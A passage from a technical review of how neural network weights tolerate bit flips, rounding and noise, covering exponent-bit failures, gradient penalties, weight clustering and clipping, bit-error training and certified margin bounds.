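In the convolutional networks, including the three large ones, memory errors either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it to the level of random guessing. By contrast, accuracy declined gradually when Cheney and colleagues zeroed weights in AlexNet's first layer. All-or-nothing failure makes average accuracy a poor measure of the risk, because an average of 70% could mean that every damaged copy works fairly well, or that most are unaffected and the rest are no better than random guessing.

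Arechiga suggested two possible reasons for the advantage of ResNet50 and InceptionV3. One was *batch normalization*, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. The other was shortcut connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Arechiga did not test either explanation separately, for example by training the same network with and without the feature. The second explanation also fits InceptionV3 poorly, because the standard version of that network has parallel branches rather than ResNet50's kind of shortcuts.

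Arechiga then estimated how often neutrons in space would cause such errors. By this estimate, ordinary commercial memory with only software error correction would be good enough for ResNet50, InceptionV3 and the larger MLPs in low Earth orbit. The work is about protecting ordinary networks and does not change the training loss.

### Why one exponent bit can ruin a network

The all-or-nothing failures follow from the way computers store numbers. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the value is

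± (1 + fraction) × 2^(stored exponent − 127).

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the number 0.15625 as an example. It equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 adds 128 to the exponent and turns the number into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. The table compares this with flips in other positions.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
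| Sign | −0.15625 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.21875 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.15625, changed by about 0.000000015 |

Only one of these flips, that of the highest exponent bit, makes the weight enormous. This bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, as almost all trained weights are, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. *The impact of Faults on DNNs* (2021) likewise found that the weights of LeNet5, a small image classifier, span such a narrow range that some bits are the same in all of them, and that the main danger is a single fault in one specific bit position. *Model Driven Analysis of Faulty IEEE-754 Scalars* reports the same pattern for floating-point numbers outside neural networks, where a random flip generally produces an error that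 is either smaller than one or extremely large.

An enormous positive weight makes its unit's output enormous whenever the input to that weight is positive. This output is so much larger than the other inputs to the next layer that the scores hardly depend on the image. If the weight is negative, the unit produces a huge negative number, which ReLU replaces with zero. This removes the unit's contribution, which usually does little harm to the network.

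Hong and colleagues measured how many parameters in 19 image classifiers were vulnerable, meaning that flipping one of the parameter's bits reduced accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. They flipped every bit of every parameter in the eight smallest networks, but used samples and tested only exponent bits in the larger ones. In 18 of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. They compared the direction of the flips in five networks, where every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1.

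The remaining network supports the explanation based on ReLU. It was a copy of a small digit classifier with ReLU replaced by PReLU, which lets negative values through. The change raised the vulnerable share from 50.2% to 99.2% because negative weights became as dangerous as positive ones.

These figures also explain why most flips do nothing. If 42.1% of VGG16's parameters are vulnerable, and only one of the 32 bits in each is dangerous, a random flip does serious damage about 1.3% of the time. Hong and colleagues give this as a conservative estimate.

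When the dangerous bit flips, the weight's position in the network hardly matters. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the most damaging single flip in each layer of three image classifiers. In every layer they report, the worst exponent flip reduced accuracy to chance, while the worst fraction flip lowered it by less than 1%.

### What later measurements confirmed and revised

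Yan and colleagues confirmed that early layers are fragile to errors of moderate size, such as sign flips, which change a weight by twice its value. In ResNet56, a 56-layer network, the worst sign flip in a first-layer weight reduced accuracy by 28.1%, compared with 6.4%, 2.1% and 0.3% in the second, third and fourth groups of weights they list. In VGG16, the largest loss was 4.2% in the first layer and at most 0.1% in the others. In the third network, NIN, however, the largest loss, 2.4%, came from a flip in the last layer. The layer differences that Cheney and colleagues found therefore largely reappear for sign flips, but they vanish for exponent flips.

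Batch normalization looks less likely as the reason for the robustness of ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Hong and colleagues trained versions of their small networks with dropout, and with dropout and batch normalization together. Dropout alone gave the largest reduction in the share of vulnerable parameters, 6.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With both techniques, the share fell by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly in two networks that classify digits. Neither of these generic regularizers offers much protection against exponent flips. Both made the weights smaller, but a flip that multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸ makes even a small weight huge.

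Batch normalization fails to contain the damage because a finished network uses the mean and variance stored during training, so an enormous value remains enormous after the rescaling. The technique also adds parameters that can themselves be corrupted. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, injected 155,000 single bit flips into a network that labels each pixel of a driving scene. The most sensitive parameter was the scale factor that multiplies batch normalization's result. The scale factors in this network lay between 0.1 and 2, and flipping the highest exponent bit of a number between 1 and 2 produces the code for "not a number", which then spreads through every later calculation. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that corrupting the stored mean or variance did negligible damage.

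A simpler explanation for the ranking of the three large classifiers is their size. Hong and colleagues measured a vulnerable share of 42.1% for VGG16, 47.8% for ResNet50 and 40.8% for InceptionV3, so a typical weight in VGG16 was no more dangerous than one in ResNet50. But VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and the other two have 26 and 27 million. If every bit is equally likely to flip, VGG16 will have about five times as many damaging flips as either of the others. This would make it the least robust of the three even if batch normalization and shortcuts had no effect.

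The role of depth has also become less clear. *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures* (2017), which studied errors in calculations rather than in stored weights, found that the number of layers had no clear effect. Yan and colleagues compared residual networks (the family that includes ResNet50) with 20, 56, 110 and 164 layers and found that the deeper ones lost more accuracy from the worst sign flip in the first layer. All these networks have shortcut connections, so shortcuts do not prevent such damage from growing with depth.

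Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, found the opposite of Arechiga's result for MLPs. They flipped each bit independently with a fixed probability and averaged about 100 trials per setting. Robustness fell as depth increased from one layer to six, and wider networks also did worse. With one bit in 100,000 flipped, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on handwritten digits, while one with 64 hidden units remained robust.

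Bacellar and colleagues attribute the effect of width to errors that accumulate when a unit has many inputs. The effect could also arise because more bits flip in the wide network. With 784 input pixels and ten classes, the wide network has about 813,000 weights and the narrow one about 51,000. At this error rate, the highest exponent bit flips in an average of about eight weights in the wide network and half a weight in the narrow one.

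Whether a larger network is more robust therefore depends on what the experiment holds fixed. A larger network has more spare capacity, and a given number of flips affects a smaller share of its weights. But at a given error rate per bit, it receives more flips. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of their network's parameters, the smaller version was more sensitive to each flip but had only a hundredth as many parameters to hit. In practice, the hardware usually determines the error rate per bit, so a result for a fixed number of flips can make a large network look safer than it is.

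The comparison between MLPs and convolutional networks does not hold for every kind of fault either. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated faults in the working registers of an 8-bit accelerator chip, rather than in the stored weights. On handwritten digits, a fault in the most sensitive registers changed the answer of a three-layer dense network about 25% of the time, but changed the answer of the convolutional network LeNet only about 2.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, where LeNet's clean accuracy was 70.8% instead of 98.6%, its figure rose to 30%. Jonckers and colleagues think the less accurate network has a smaller margin for error, so smaller disturbances change its answer. This would make the margin a natural target for training, though they did not measure it.

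Experiments with single flips can also understate the danger from real radiation. For *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), researchers exposed graphics processors running YOLOv3, an object-detection network, to a neutron beam. The rate of wrong detections was 8.66 times the rate found by injecting single bit flips in software. Radiation can disturb the processor's logic as well as its memory, and one particle can corrupt many values at once. Arechiga's estimate for low Earth orbit leaves out such faults because it considers only flips in stored parameters.

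The number format has turned out to matter more than most features of the architecture. Bacellar and colleagues found that floating-point networks collapsed once about one bit in 100,000 had flipped, while networks with binary weights remained usable up to about one in 1,000. Their theory explains the gap. If each bit of a B-bit integer flips with probability p, the variance of the error is

p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3,

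measured in squared steps of the integer scale. For 8 bits and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation is about 15 steps out of a range of 256. In the floating-point case, the rare exponent flips dominate the average squared error, which is astronomically large even when p is tiny. A training method that minimized this average would be responding almost entirely to events that most copies of the network never experience.

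Integer formats also have weak points. In the 8-bit network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested, the biases were still 32-bit integers and were more sensitive to flips than the 8-bit weights. When a layer's weights share one floating-point scale factor, a flip in that factor can corrupt the whole layer. But scale factors take up a tiny share of the memory, and a flip in an ordinary integer weight has a limited effect. Hong and colleagues found that storing a digit classifier's weights in low precision reduced the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. Stutz and colleagues developed their training methods against random bit flips for fixed-point weights, where the effect of a flip is limited in the same way.

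## 2019 to 2021: penalties for rounding and flipped bits

Storing weights as integers limits the damage from a flipped bit but introduces rounding errors. Around 2020, researchers tried to make networks tolerate such errors in their weights by penalizing the slopes of the loss, pulling the weights into two clusters, or capping the size of the weights.

### Penalizing the slopes of the loss

Suppose a phone runs a network at full precision while its battery is above 80% and switches to a 4-bit version below 20%. Alizadeh and colleagues wanted a single set of weights that would work at both precisions. The usual method, *quantization-aware fine-tuning*, rounds the weights during training so that the network adapts to the errors. But this prepares the network for only one number of bits, and accuracy can collapse at another.

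Their alternative follows from the worst-case formula e · Σᵢ |gᵢ|. The limit e depends on the number of bits, but the sum of absolute slopes does not, so a smaller sum reduces the first-order damage at every precision. Because low-precision hardware also rounds *activations*, the values that one layer passes to the next, the penalty includes their slopes as well. Training minimizes

loss + λ (Σᵢ |∂loss/∂wᵢ| + Σⱼ |∂loss/∂yⱼ|),

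where the wᵢ are the weights and the yⱼ are the activations.

The sum of absolute values is the *L1 norm* of the gradient. Earlier methods had penalized the *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of squares. The L2 norm gives the worst case when the perturbation as a whole has a limited length. Rounding limits each error separately, so the total length grows with the number of weights. For n weights, the L1 norm can be up to √n times the L2 norm, or about 3,400 times for the roughly 11.6 million weights of a ResNet-18. A small L2 norm therefore guarantees little about the worst rounding error.

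But real rounding errors are rarely the worst case. Alizadeh and colleagues found them spread evenly between minus half and plus half the grid spacing. If such errors are independent of one another and of the slopes, the slope term has a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the L2 norm of the slopes times the grid spacing, divided by √12. The L2 norm is therefore more relevant for typical rounding errors, and theory alone does not show that an L1 penalty should work better.

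The penalty takes a lot of computation because training with it requires second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change as the weights move. If sᵢ is the sign of gᵢ, the slope of the weight part of the penalty with respect to weight j is Σᵢ sᵢHᵢⱼ. In the two-weight network with u = 2, v = 1 and a desired output of 3, the slopes of the loss are −1 and −2, so the penalty is 3. The Hessian has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The slopes of the penalty are therefore −(1 + 1) = −2 for u and −(1 + 4) = −5 for v, so raising either weight reduces the penalty.

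Software can calculate these sums without storing the whole Hessian, but the extra work lengthened one pass through the ImageNet training data from 33 minutes to 4 hours and 45 minutes for ResNet-18 on a single graphics card. On CIFAR-10, the time rose from 24 seconds to 3 minutes and 29 seconds. Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that the L1 norm falls without the penalty for much of ordinary training, so they applied the penalty only in the last 15 passes or in a separate fine-tuning phase. On ImageNet, 15 passes with the penalty still add about 63 hours.

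The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small classifier modelled on VGG. Both rounded versions use 4-bit activations. Defensive Quantization is an earlier method that limits how much each layer can amplify a disturbance.

| Training | Full precision | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.49% | 79.10% | 11.47% |
| Defensive Quantization | 91.51% | 86.30% | 30.86% |
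| L2 gradient penalty | 91.88% | 86.64% | 63.93% |
| L1 gradient penalty | 92.63% | 89.74% | 85.99% |
| Fine-tuned for 8-bit weights | – | 91.28% | 32.83% |
| Fine-tuned for 4-bit weights | – | – | 89.79% |

The L1 penalty did clearly better than the L2 penalty, without lowering clean accuracy. Fine-tuning was better at the precision it targeted, but the network fine-tuned for 8-bit weights failed with 4-bit weights.

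Part of the L1 penalty's benefit is unrelated to weight errors. Reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4 while keeping the activations at 4 bits isolates the effect of coarser weights. In the VGG-style network, this step lowered accuracy by 67.6 percentage points without a penalty and 3.8 points with the L1 penalty, so the penalty greatly improved tolerance to weight errors. In a ResNet-18, the same step lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points without the penalty and 1.1 with it. The penalty raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by more than three points at both weight precisions, but most of that gain probably came from better tolerance of rounded activations.

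On ImageNet, Alizadeh and colleagues first set the penalty strength λ as high as they could without harming full-precision accuracy. With 6-bit weights and activations, ResNet-18 then scored 66.39%, compared with 63.80% without the penalty. With 4 bits, it scored 0.22%, which is close to guessing. A stronger penalty raised the 4-bit score to 55.32%, not far below the 57.50% from fine-tuning for 4 bits, but it lowered full-precision accuracy from 69.70% to 64.02%.

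The penalty also assumes a fixed grid spacing, but many number formats scale the grid to cover the largest weight. Training can then lower the penalty without making the network more robust. If batch normalization follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged and halves the gradient with respect to those weights. The penalty falls, but the grid spacing doubles, so rounding does as much damage as before. Multiplying each layer's gradient by its grid spacing in the penalty would fix this.

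### A gradient penalty for networks that store an image

An *implicit neural representation* is a small network that stores a single image, sound or video in its weights. Given the coordinates of a pixel, for example, it returns the pixel's colour. The weights are the stored copy of the image, so any weight error shows up in the picture. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Implicit Neural Representations Against Weight Perturbations*, trained such networks on

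mean squared error + λ · (L2 norm of the gradient).

They chose the L2 norm, which Alizadeh and colleagues had found weaker for rounding. But it suits Gaussian noise, because the typical first-order effect of that noise is proportional to the L2 norm.

The baseline was SIREN, a network that uses sine functions in place of ReLU, trained on squared error alone. Zhou and colleagues measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). A gain of 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in squared error. The largest gain they report is 7.5 dB, a squared error 5.6 times smaller, for a medical CT image with noisy weights. With intact weights, the penalized network was 2.82 dB worse than SIREN. The trade-off was much less favourable for a sound recording, where the penalized network gained at most 2.93 dB with noisy weights and lost 8.04 dB with intact ones.

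On three standard test photographs, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced SIREN to between 12.4 and 15.7 dB, and the penalty recovered about 2 dB. When 0.1% of the weights were set to zero instead, the penalty improved the results by 2.9 to 5.1 dB. Even the improved images were poor. The best result under Gaussian noise was 17.6 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 13% of the full brightness range.

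The results also depend on λ. Zhou and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 0.5 on four photographs under Gaussian noise. The best value was 0.5 for two photographs, 0.1 for the third and 0.2 for the fourth. On one photograph, the gap between the best and worst values was 1.97 dB, about as much as the penalty's improvement over SIREN in the main comparison. A classifier can use one good choice of λ for every later input, but an implicit representation stores only one signal, so each new signal may need its own search.

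The derivation also contains an error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the gradient of the loss gradient's L2 norm is the loss gradient divided by its length, so the method needs only first derivatives. The correct expression multiplies that vector by the Hessian. In the two-weight network, their formula gives (−0.45, −0.89), and the correct result is (−1.34, −4.02). An update based on their formula would point in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent and change only the length of the step, so it would not steer the network toward weights that tolerate errors. Software that differentiates the penalty automatically would include the Hessian factor, and the measured gains are evidence for a gradient penalty only if the experiments included it.

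Even the correct penalty has the same value for all networks that fit the signal perfectly, because the gradient over the whole signal is zero at every minimum of the loss, whether flat or sharp. A run that fully minimized both terms would therefore lose no clean quality. The drops of 2.82 and 8.04 dB suggest that the penalized runs stopped short of that point.

In the same comparison, noise injection scored below plain SIREN on all three photographs under Gaussian noise, even though it trains on that kind of error. Poor settings for the competing methods may explain part of the new loss's advantage.

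### Pulling the weights into two clusters

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, studied networks whose weights an attacker can change one bit at a time. Their *piecewise clustering* penalty treats the positive and negative weights in each layer as separate groups and pulls each group toward its own mean. He (2020), in *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference System*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the same work, gives the training objective as

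loss + λ Σ (‖W⁺ − mean of W⁺‖ + ‖W⁻ − mean of W⁻‖),

where the sum runs over the layers, W⁺ and W⁻ are a layer's positive and negative weights, and ‖·‖ is the L2 norm.

For positive weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the penalty is about 0.37. Minimizing it raises the two small weights and lowers the large one, whereas weight decay would shrink all three. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it requires no second derivatives or extra pass through the network and adds little training time.

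Clustering helps because the largest weight in a layer sets the scale of the integer format. If the largest weight is 0.5, flipping the highest bit of any weight changes it by about 0.5. That is ten times the size of a typical weight of 0.05, so a weight that hardly mattered can dominate its unit. If clustering reduces the largest weight to 0.1 and leaves the typical weight at 0.05, the same flip changes a weight by only about twice the typical size.

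The penalty does not directly measure the ratio between the largest and the typical weight, which is what matters. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor lowers the penalty, but a flipped bit still does just as much damage relative to the weights. Dividing each term by the mean size of the weights in its group would stop this shrinking from lowering the penalty.

He and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 by counting how many flips a search for damaging bits needed to push accuracy below 11% (guessing gives 10%). The table shows averages over five trials for ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. All versions store each weight in 8 bits, except the one with one-bit weights.

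| Training | Clean accuracy | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.84% | 28.0 |
| Piecewise clustering | 90.02% | 58.8 |
| One-bit weights | 88.36% | 541.2 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 88.11% | 6.8 |
| Training on attacked weights | 87.72% | 9.6 |

Clustering roughly doubled the number of bit flips needed and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The conference paper's abstract reports much larger factors, 19.3 for ResNet-20 and 480.1 for VGG-11, but these are for one-bit weights, which take only two values per layer, one positive and one negative. He describes clustering as a milder version of this restriction that preserves more accuracy.

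The L1 penalty on the weights, a generic regularizer that pushes many of them to zero, made the network about four times easier to disable. According to He et al., this happens because a sparse network depends heavily on its few remaining weights.

Training directly on attacked weights did not help either. He suggests this is because many different combinations of flips can disable the network, and each attack during training reveals only one. In one-bit training, by contrast, about 300 weights changed sign at each step even at a low learning rate, which He compares to training with bit-flip noise.

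The benefit of clustering depended on the network and on λ. In He's experiments, when λ for the 8-bit ResNet-20 was five times the best value, clean accuracy fell to 85.58% and the number of flips needed fell to 43.5. In VGG-11 with 6-bit weights, the weakest of the three penalties raised the number of flips needed from 20.6 to 31.4, but the two stronger ones cut it to about 11.5. With 4-bit weights, the best setting raised the average from 49.3 to 82.6, but the standard deviation across the five trials was 43. A stronger penalty does not reliably give more protection, so a user would have to test the chosen setting.

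A better search might also need fewer flips. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) tested clustering against several other attacks. Clustering increased the number of flips each attack needed, but the paper's own attack still succeeded every time. Clustering also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%. Doubling the network's width without adding a penalty also increased the number of flips needed, but by less than clustering did.

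Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, considered clustering the best existing defence for quantized networks. Their method changes the outputs instead of the weights, representing each class by a pattern spread over several outputs. A weight change meant to affect one class therefore tends to disturb others, which makes it easier to notice. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, targeted attacks needed up to five times as many flips against this defence as against clustering. The two methods can also work together.

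### Capping the weights

When flips are rare, protecting the memory may be simpler than changing the training. In ResNet56, a flipped sign bit could reduce accuracy by as much as 28%. Yan and colleagues cut this worst-case loss to 0.27% with an error-correcting code that needed an average of 0.24 extra bits per weight. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues proposed protections that need neither retraining nor extra memory. Low-voltage memory is harder to protect because it has too many wrong bits for common codes to repair.

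Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, combined three measures for such memory: a more robust integer format, a cap on the weights, and training on random bit errors. The cap, called *weight clipping*, sets any weight above a limit m to m and any weight below −m to −m at each training step. This amounts to a penalty that is zero inside the limits and infinite outside them. Clipping adds almost no training time.

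*Random bit error training* runs each batch of images through the network twice, once with the intact rounded weights and once after flipping each bit with probability p. It adds the two gradients and applies the sum to the underlying full-precision weights. On average, this minimizes

loss(w) + loss(w with random bit errors),

at about twice the cost of ordinary training. Bit errors from the very start can prevent the network from learning at all, so on CIFAR-10 Stutz and colleagues introduced them only once the loss had fallen below 1.75.

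The main experiments used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, so flipping 1% of the bits produces about 440,000 errors. The table shows the percentage of test images the network misclassified, averaged over 50 random draws of bit errors. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Method | No flips | 0.5% of bits | 1% of bits | 1.5% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit format | 4.36 | 24.76 | 72.65 | 87.40 |
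| Robust 8-bit format | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Training on 1% bit errors | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |

At 1% bit errors, the three measures together reduced the network's error by about 65 percentage points. The number format accounted for 41 of these, clipping for 23, and training on bit errors for less than 2. These shares depend on the order in which Stutz and colleagues added the measures, but training on bit errors was not a substitute for clipping. Training on bit errors without clipping allowed the largest weights to grow, and the network's confidence fell slightly more under bit errors than with clipping at 0.1 alone.

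The number format improved robustness through details that barely affect clean accuracy. The robust version rounds to the nearest integer instead of discarding the fraction, fits its range to the smallest and largest weight in each layer, and stores the result as an unsigned integer. With 4-bit weights and clipping, discarding the fraction instead of rounding raised the error at 1% flipped bits from 10.62% to 90.36%. In a study that introduced a new penalty and a new number format together, it would be easy to attribute the format's contribution to the penalty.

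The standard format already gives each layer its own range. If the whole network shares one range, its largest weight determines how far a flipped bit can move any weight. With 0.05% of the bits flipped, the error was 86.01% with a shared range and 5.51% with a separate range for each layer.

### Why a cap helps when errors grow with the weights

Smaller weights alone do not explain why clipping works. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not improve robustness when the integer range adapts to the weights, and Stutz and colleagues found that clipping at 0.1 even increased the average error relative to the weights.

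The benefit comes from having more weights contribute to the output. For example, a unit might have to output 1 from a weighted sum of ten inputs, each equal to 1. The table compares three sets of weights for this unit in a format whose range matches the largest weight, so flipping the highest bit changes a weight by about that amount.

| Weights | Total | Change from one flip | Change relative to the total |
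|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1, nine of 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| One of 0.1, nine of 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Ten of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

The second row is the first row scaled down, and it is no more robust. If the weights are capped at 0.1 and must total 1, only the third row is possible. In general, if n weights capped at m must total S, then m must be at least S/n. Flipping the highest bit of a weight can therefore change the total by as little as 1/n of its value, which happens when every weight is at the cap. This ideal resembles He's two clusters and is the opposite of what an L1 penalty on the weights produces.

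Weight decay also favours spreading an output over many weights, but it penalises every nonzero weight. A cap lets weights grow freely up to a limit, so the network can still produce a large output by using more weights.

Training must also favor large outputs, or the network could satisfy the cap by producing small scores. In these experiments, cross-entropy created that pressure because it keeps rewarding larger margins. Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with *label smoothing*, a generic regularizer that trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 90% instead of 100%. If the pressure for confident answers causes the spreading, label smoothing should weaken the benefit of clipping. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified.

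| Cap | No flips | 1% of bits | 1% of bits, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32 | 32.05 | – |
| 0.15 | 4.42 | 13.08 | 29.40 |
| 0.1 | 4.82 | 8.93 | 10.59 |
| 0.05 | 5.44 | 7.18 | 7.30 |
| 0.025 | 7.10 | 8.18 | – |

With the loosest cap, label smoothing undid most of the improvement, as the explanation predicts. With a cap of 0.05, it made almost no difference, perhaps because the network then needs many weights to give an answer even 90% probability. At 0.025, the network could no longer give confident answers with intact weights, and its clean error rose sharply.

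The cap also reduced the effect of bit errors on the network's confidence. When 1% of the bits flipped, average confidence in its answers fell from 97% to 78% without a cap, but only from 96% to 95% with a cap of 0.05.

This explanation is less complete for layers followed by normalization, which cancels the overall scale of the weights before it. The network in these experiments used *group normalization*, which computes a new mean and variance for each image, because batch normalization was consistently less robust to bit errors. Capping a convolutional layer's weights therefore does not by itself limit the scores, so the limit has to come from the last layer and the normalization layers' learned scale factors.

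Clipping also made the network more robust to random noise on every weight. The maximum size of the noise was proportional to the range of the weights, similar to the relative error in analog hardware. When Stutz and colleagues rounded the weights only after training, clipping at 0.1 still reduced the error at 1% flipped bits from 30.58% to 9.80%.

### What training on bit errors adds

With 1% of bits flipped, a cap of 0.05 without bit error training gave an error of 7.18%, slightly better than the 7.41% from a cap of 0.1 with such training. At this rate of flipped bits, a tighter cap can therefore replace bit error training, which takes more computation. However, the tighter cap has a higher clean error, at 5.44% compared with 4.90% for the looser cap with bit error training.

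Bit error training matters more when the errors are larger or each weight has fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, a cap of 0.1 and 1.5% of bits flipped, it reduced the error from 15.79% to 9.77%. The most extreme case was a network for handwritten digits with 2-bit weights and 12.5% of its bits flipped. With clipping alone, the network's error was 90%, the same as random guessing. Adding bit error training reduced it to 0.9%.

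The errors used in training have to vary. Earlier work had measured the faulty cells of a particular chip and trained the network on exactly those faults. Stutz and colleagues imitated this by training on one fixed pattern of faults that affected 2.5% of the bits. The network had an error of 7.87% on that pattern, but 14.14% when they kept only some of the same faults, affecting 1% of the bits. The network had come to rely on the missing faults, so raising the voltage to make the memory more reliable would have increased the network's error.

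A cap of 0.15 reduced this problem. The network then misclassified 7.41% of the images at the full rate and 8.50% at the lower one. But it still misclassified 61.59% when a random 2.5% of the bits were wrong in a pattern not used in training.

Training on fresh random errors carried over to real memory. Stutz and colleagues took a network with a cap of 0.05, trained it with random errors in 1.5% of its bits, and tested it on fault patterns measured on two chips. On the first chip, the network's error was 7.04% with about 0.86% of the bits wrong and 9.37% with about 2.75% wrong. The second chip's faults lined up along columns and mostly turned zeros into ones, unlike the independent errors in training. The network's error on that chip was 9.00% with about 1.08% of the bits wrong.

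## 2021: the margin bound and loss function of Tsai et al.

Weight clipping and bit error training reduce the average damage from random errors, but they do not guarantee that any particular prediction will survive. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) computed such guarantees, called *certificates*. A certificate gives a limit e for a given image such that changing each weight by at most e cannot change the network's answer. Tsai and colleagues wanted a guarantee that could be computed quickly enough to use at every training step, so they derived a formula for how far the margin can fall and added it to the loss.

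### Certificates for single predictions

No known algorithm efficiently computes the largest safe limit for an image, so Weng and colleagues look for a smaller one that they can prove safe. If the errors affect a single layer, each unit in that layer has a known range of possible sums. ReLU is linear over a range that stays on one side of zero. If the range crosses zero, the method encloses ReLU between two parallel lines. For sums y between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1).

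Doing this in every later layer bounds each class score above and below by linear functions of the damaged weights. The extreme values of these functions are easy to find. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. A bisection search finds the largest e for which the prediction is safe. If several layers contain errors, the errors multiply one another, so the method instead carries a lower and an upper limit for each unit from layer to layer.

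The table gives results for a network with ten dense layers trained on handwritten digits. The last column shows the largest change to any weight in a *fault sneaking attack*, a targeted attack that alters a single layer.

| Damaged layer | Certified limit | Change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

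Weng and colleagues say the limits fall because the linear approximation gets looser as it passes through more layers and because earlier layers are more vulnerable. Looseness probably explains most of the fall, because between layers 10 and 7 the certified limit shrinks by a factor of about 4,000, while the attack's changes shrink by less than half. But the attack does not look for the smallest damaging change to one image, so the gap between the columns is only a rough guide.

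They also used the certificates in rounding, where no weight could move by more than its median certified limit over 100 training images. This raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer house-number classifier by around 10%. In a six-layer network with 6-bit weights, accuracy was 83.4% with the smallest certified limit, 83% with the largest, and 76.1% with ten times the largest. But if the limits in the early layers are as small as those in the table, they are far below half a step of a 6-bit grid, and rounding can hardly keep the weights within them. The gain is therefore better evidence for keeping rounded weights close to the originals than for the certificates.

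A training program could minimize a certified bound directly. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) presented software that derives linear bounds for almost any network and differentiates them. They applied it to the weights to train a network with a provably flat loss surface. They warn that the simpler method, which tracks only lower and upper limits, can give very loose bounds and make training unstable.

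Tsai and colleagues objected that the certificates of Weng and colleagues need extra optimization and computing time, and that the resulting expressions are too complicated for studying accuracy on new data. Ordinary adversarial training did not seem a simple alternative either. An attack on images leaves the weights for training to change, but an attack on the weights changes the same numbers as training, in the opposite direction. A formula for the worst case removes the need for an attack step.

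### Following an error to the margin

Suppose a network has L layers, errors affect only layer k, and no weight moves by more than e. The sum that a unit in layer k computes can then change by at most e times the summed absolute values of its inputs. The change reaches this maximum when every weight moves by e, up where its input is positive and down where it is negative, or the reverse. If the activation function is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does, it cannot enlarge the change.

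The next layer has intact weights but receives inputs that are wrong by up to this amount. A unit with weights 0.5, −2 and 1 can multiply the error by 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 if each input error has the most harmful sign. The largest such sum in a layer, its *largest absolute row sum*, limits the growth of the error for every unit in the layer. Each later hidden layer multiplies the limit by its own largest absolute row sum.

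The margin between two classes depends on the difference between their rows of output weights. The last step therefore multiplies the error by D, the summed absolute values of that difference. Let S(z) be the summed absolute values of a layer's inputs z, and let Rₘ be the largest absolute row sum of layer m. Then

fall in margin ≤ e · S(zₖ₋₁) · Rₖ₊₁ · … · R_(L−1) · D,

where zₖ₋₁ is the output of layer k − 1 and z₀ is the image.

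If the errors are in the output layer, nothing comes after them. They can lower every weight of one class by e and raise every weight of the other by e, so

fall in margin ≤ 2e · S(z_(L−1)).

When every layer contains errors, the damaged weights also receive damaged inputs. The change in a layer's sums then has two parts: the intact weights times the error in the inputs, and the errors in the weights times the damaged inputs. Adding up the contributions of all the layers gives

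η = e · D · Σₖ S(z*ₖ₋₁) · Rₖ₊₁ · … · R_(L−1) + 2e · S(z*_(L−1)),

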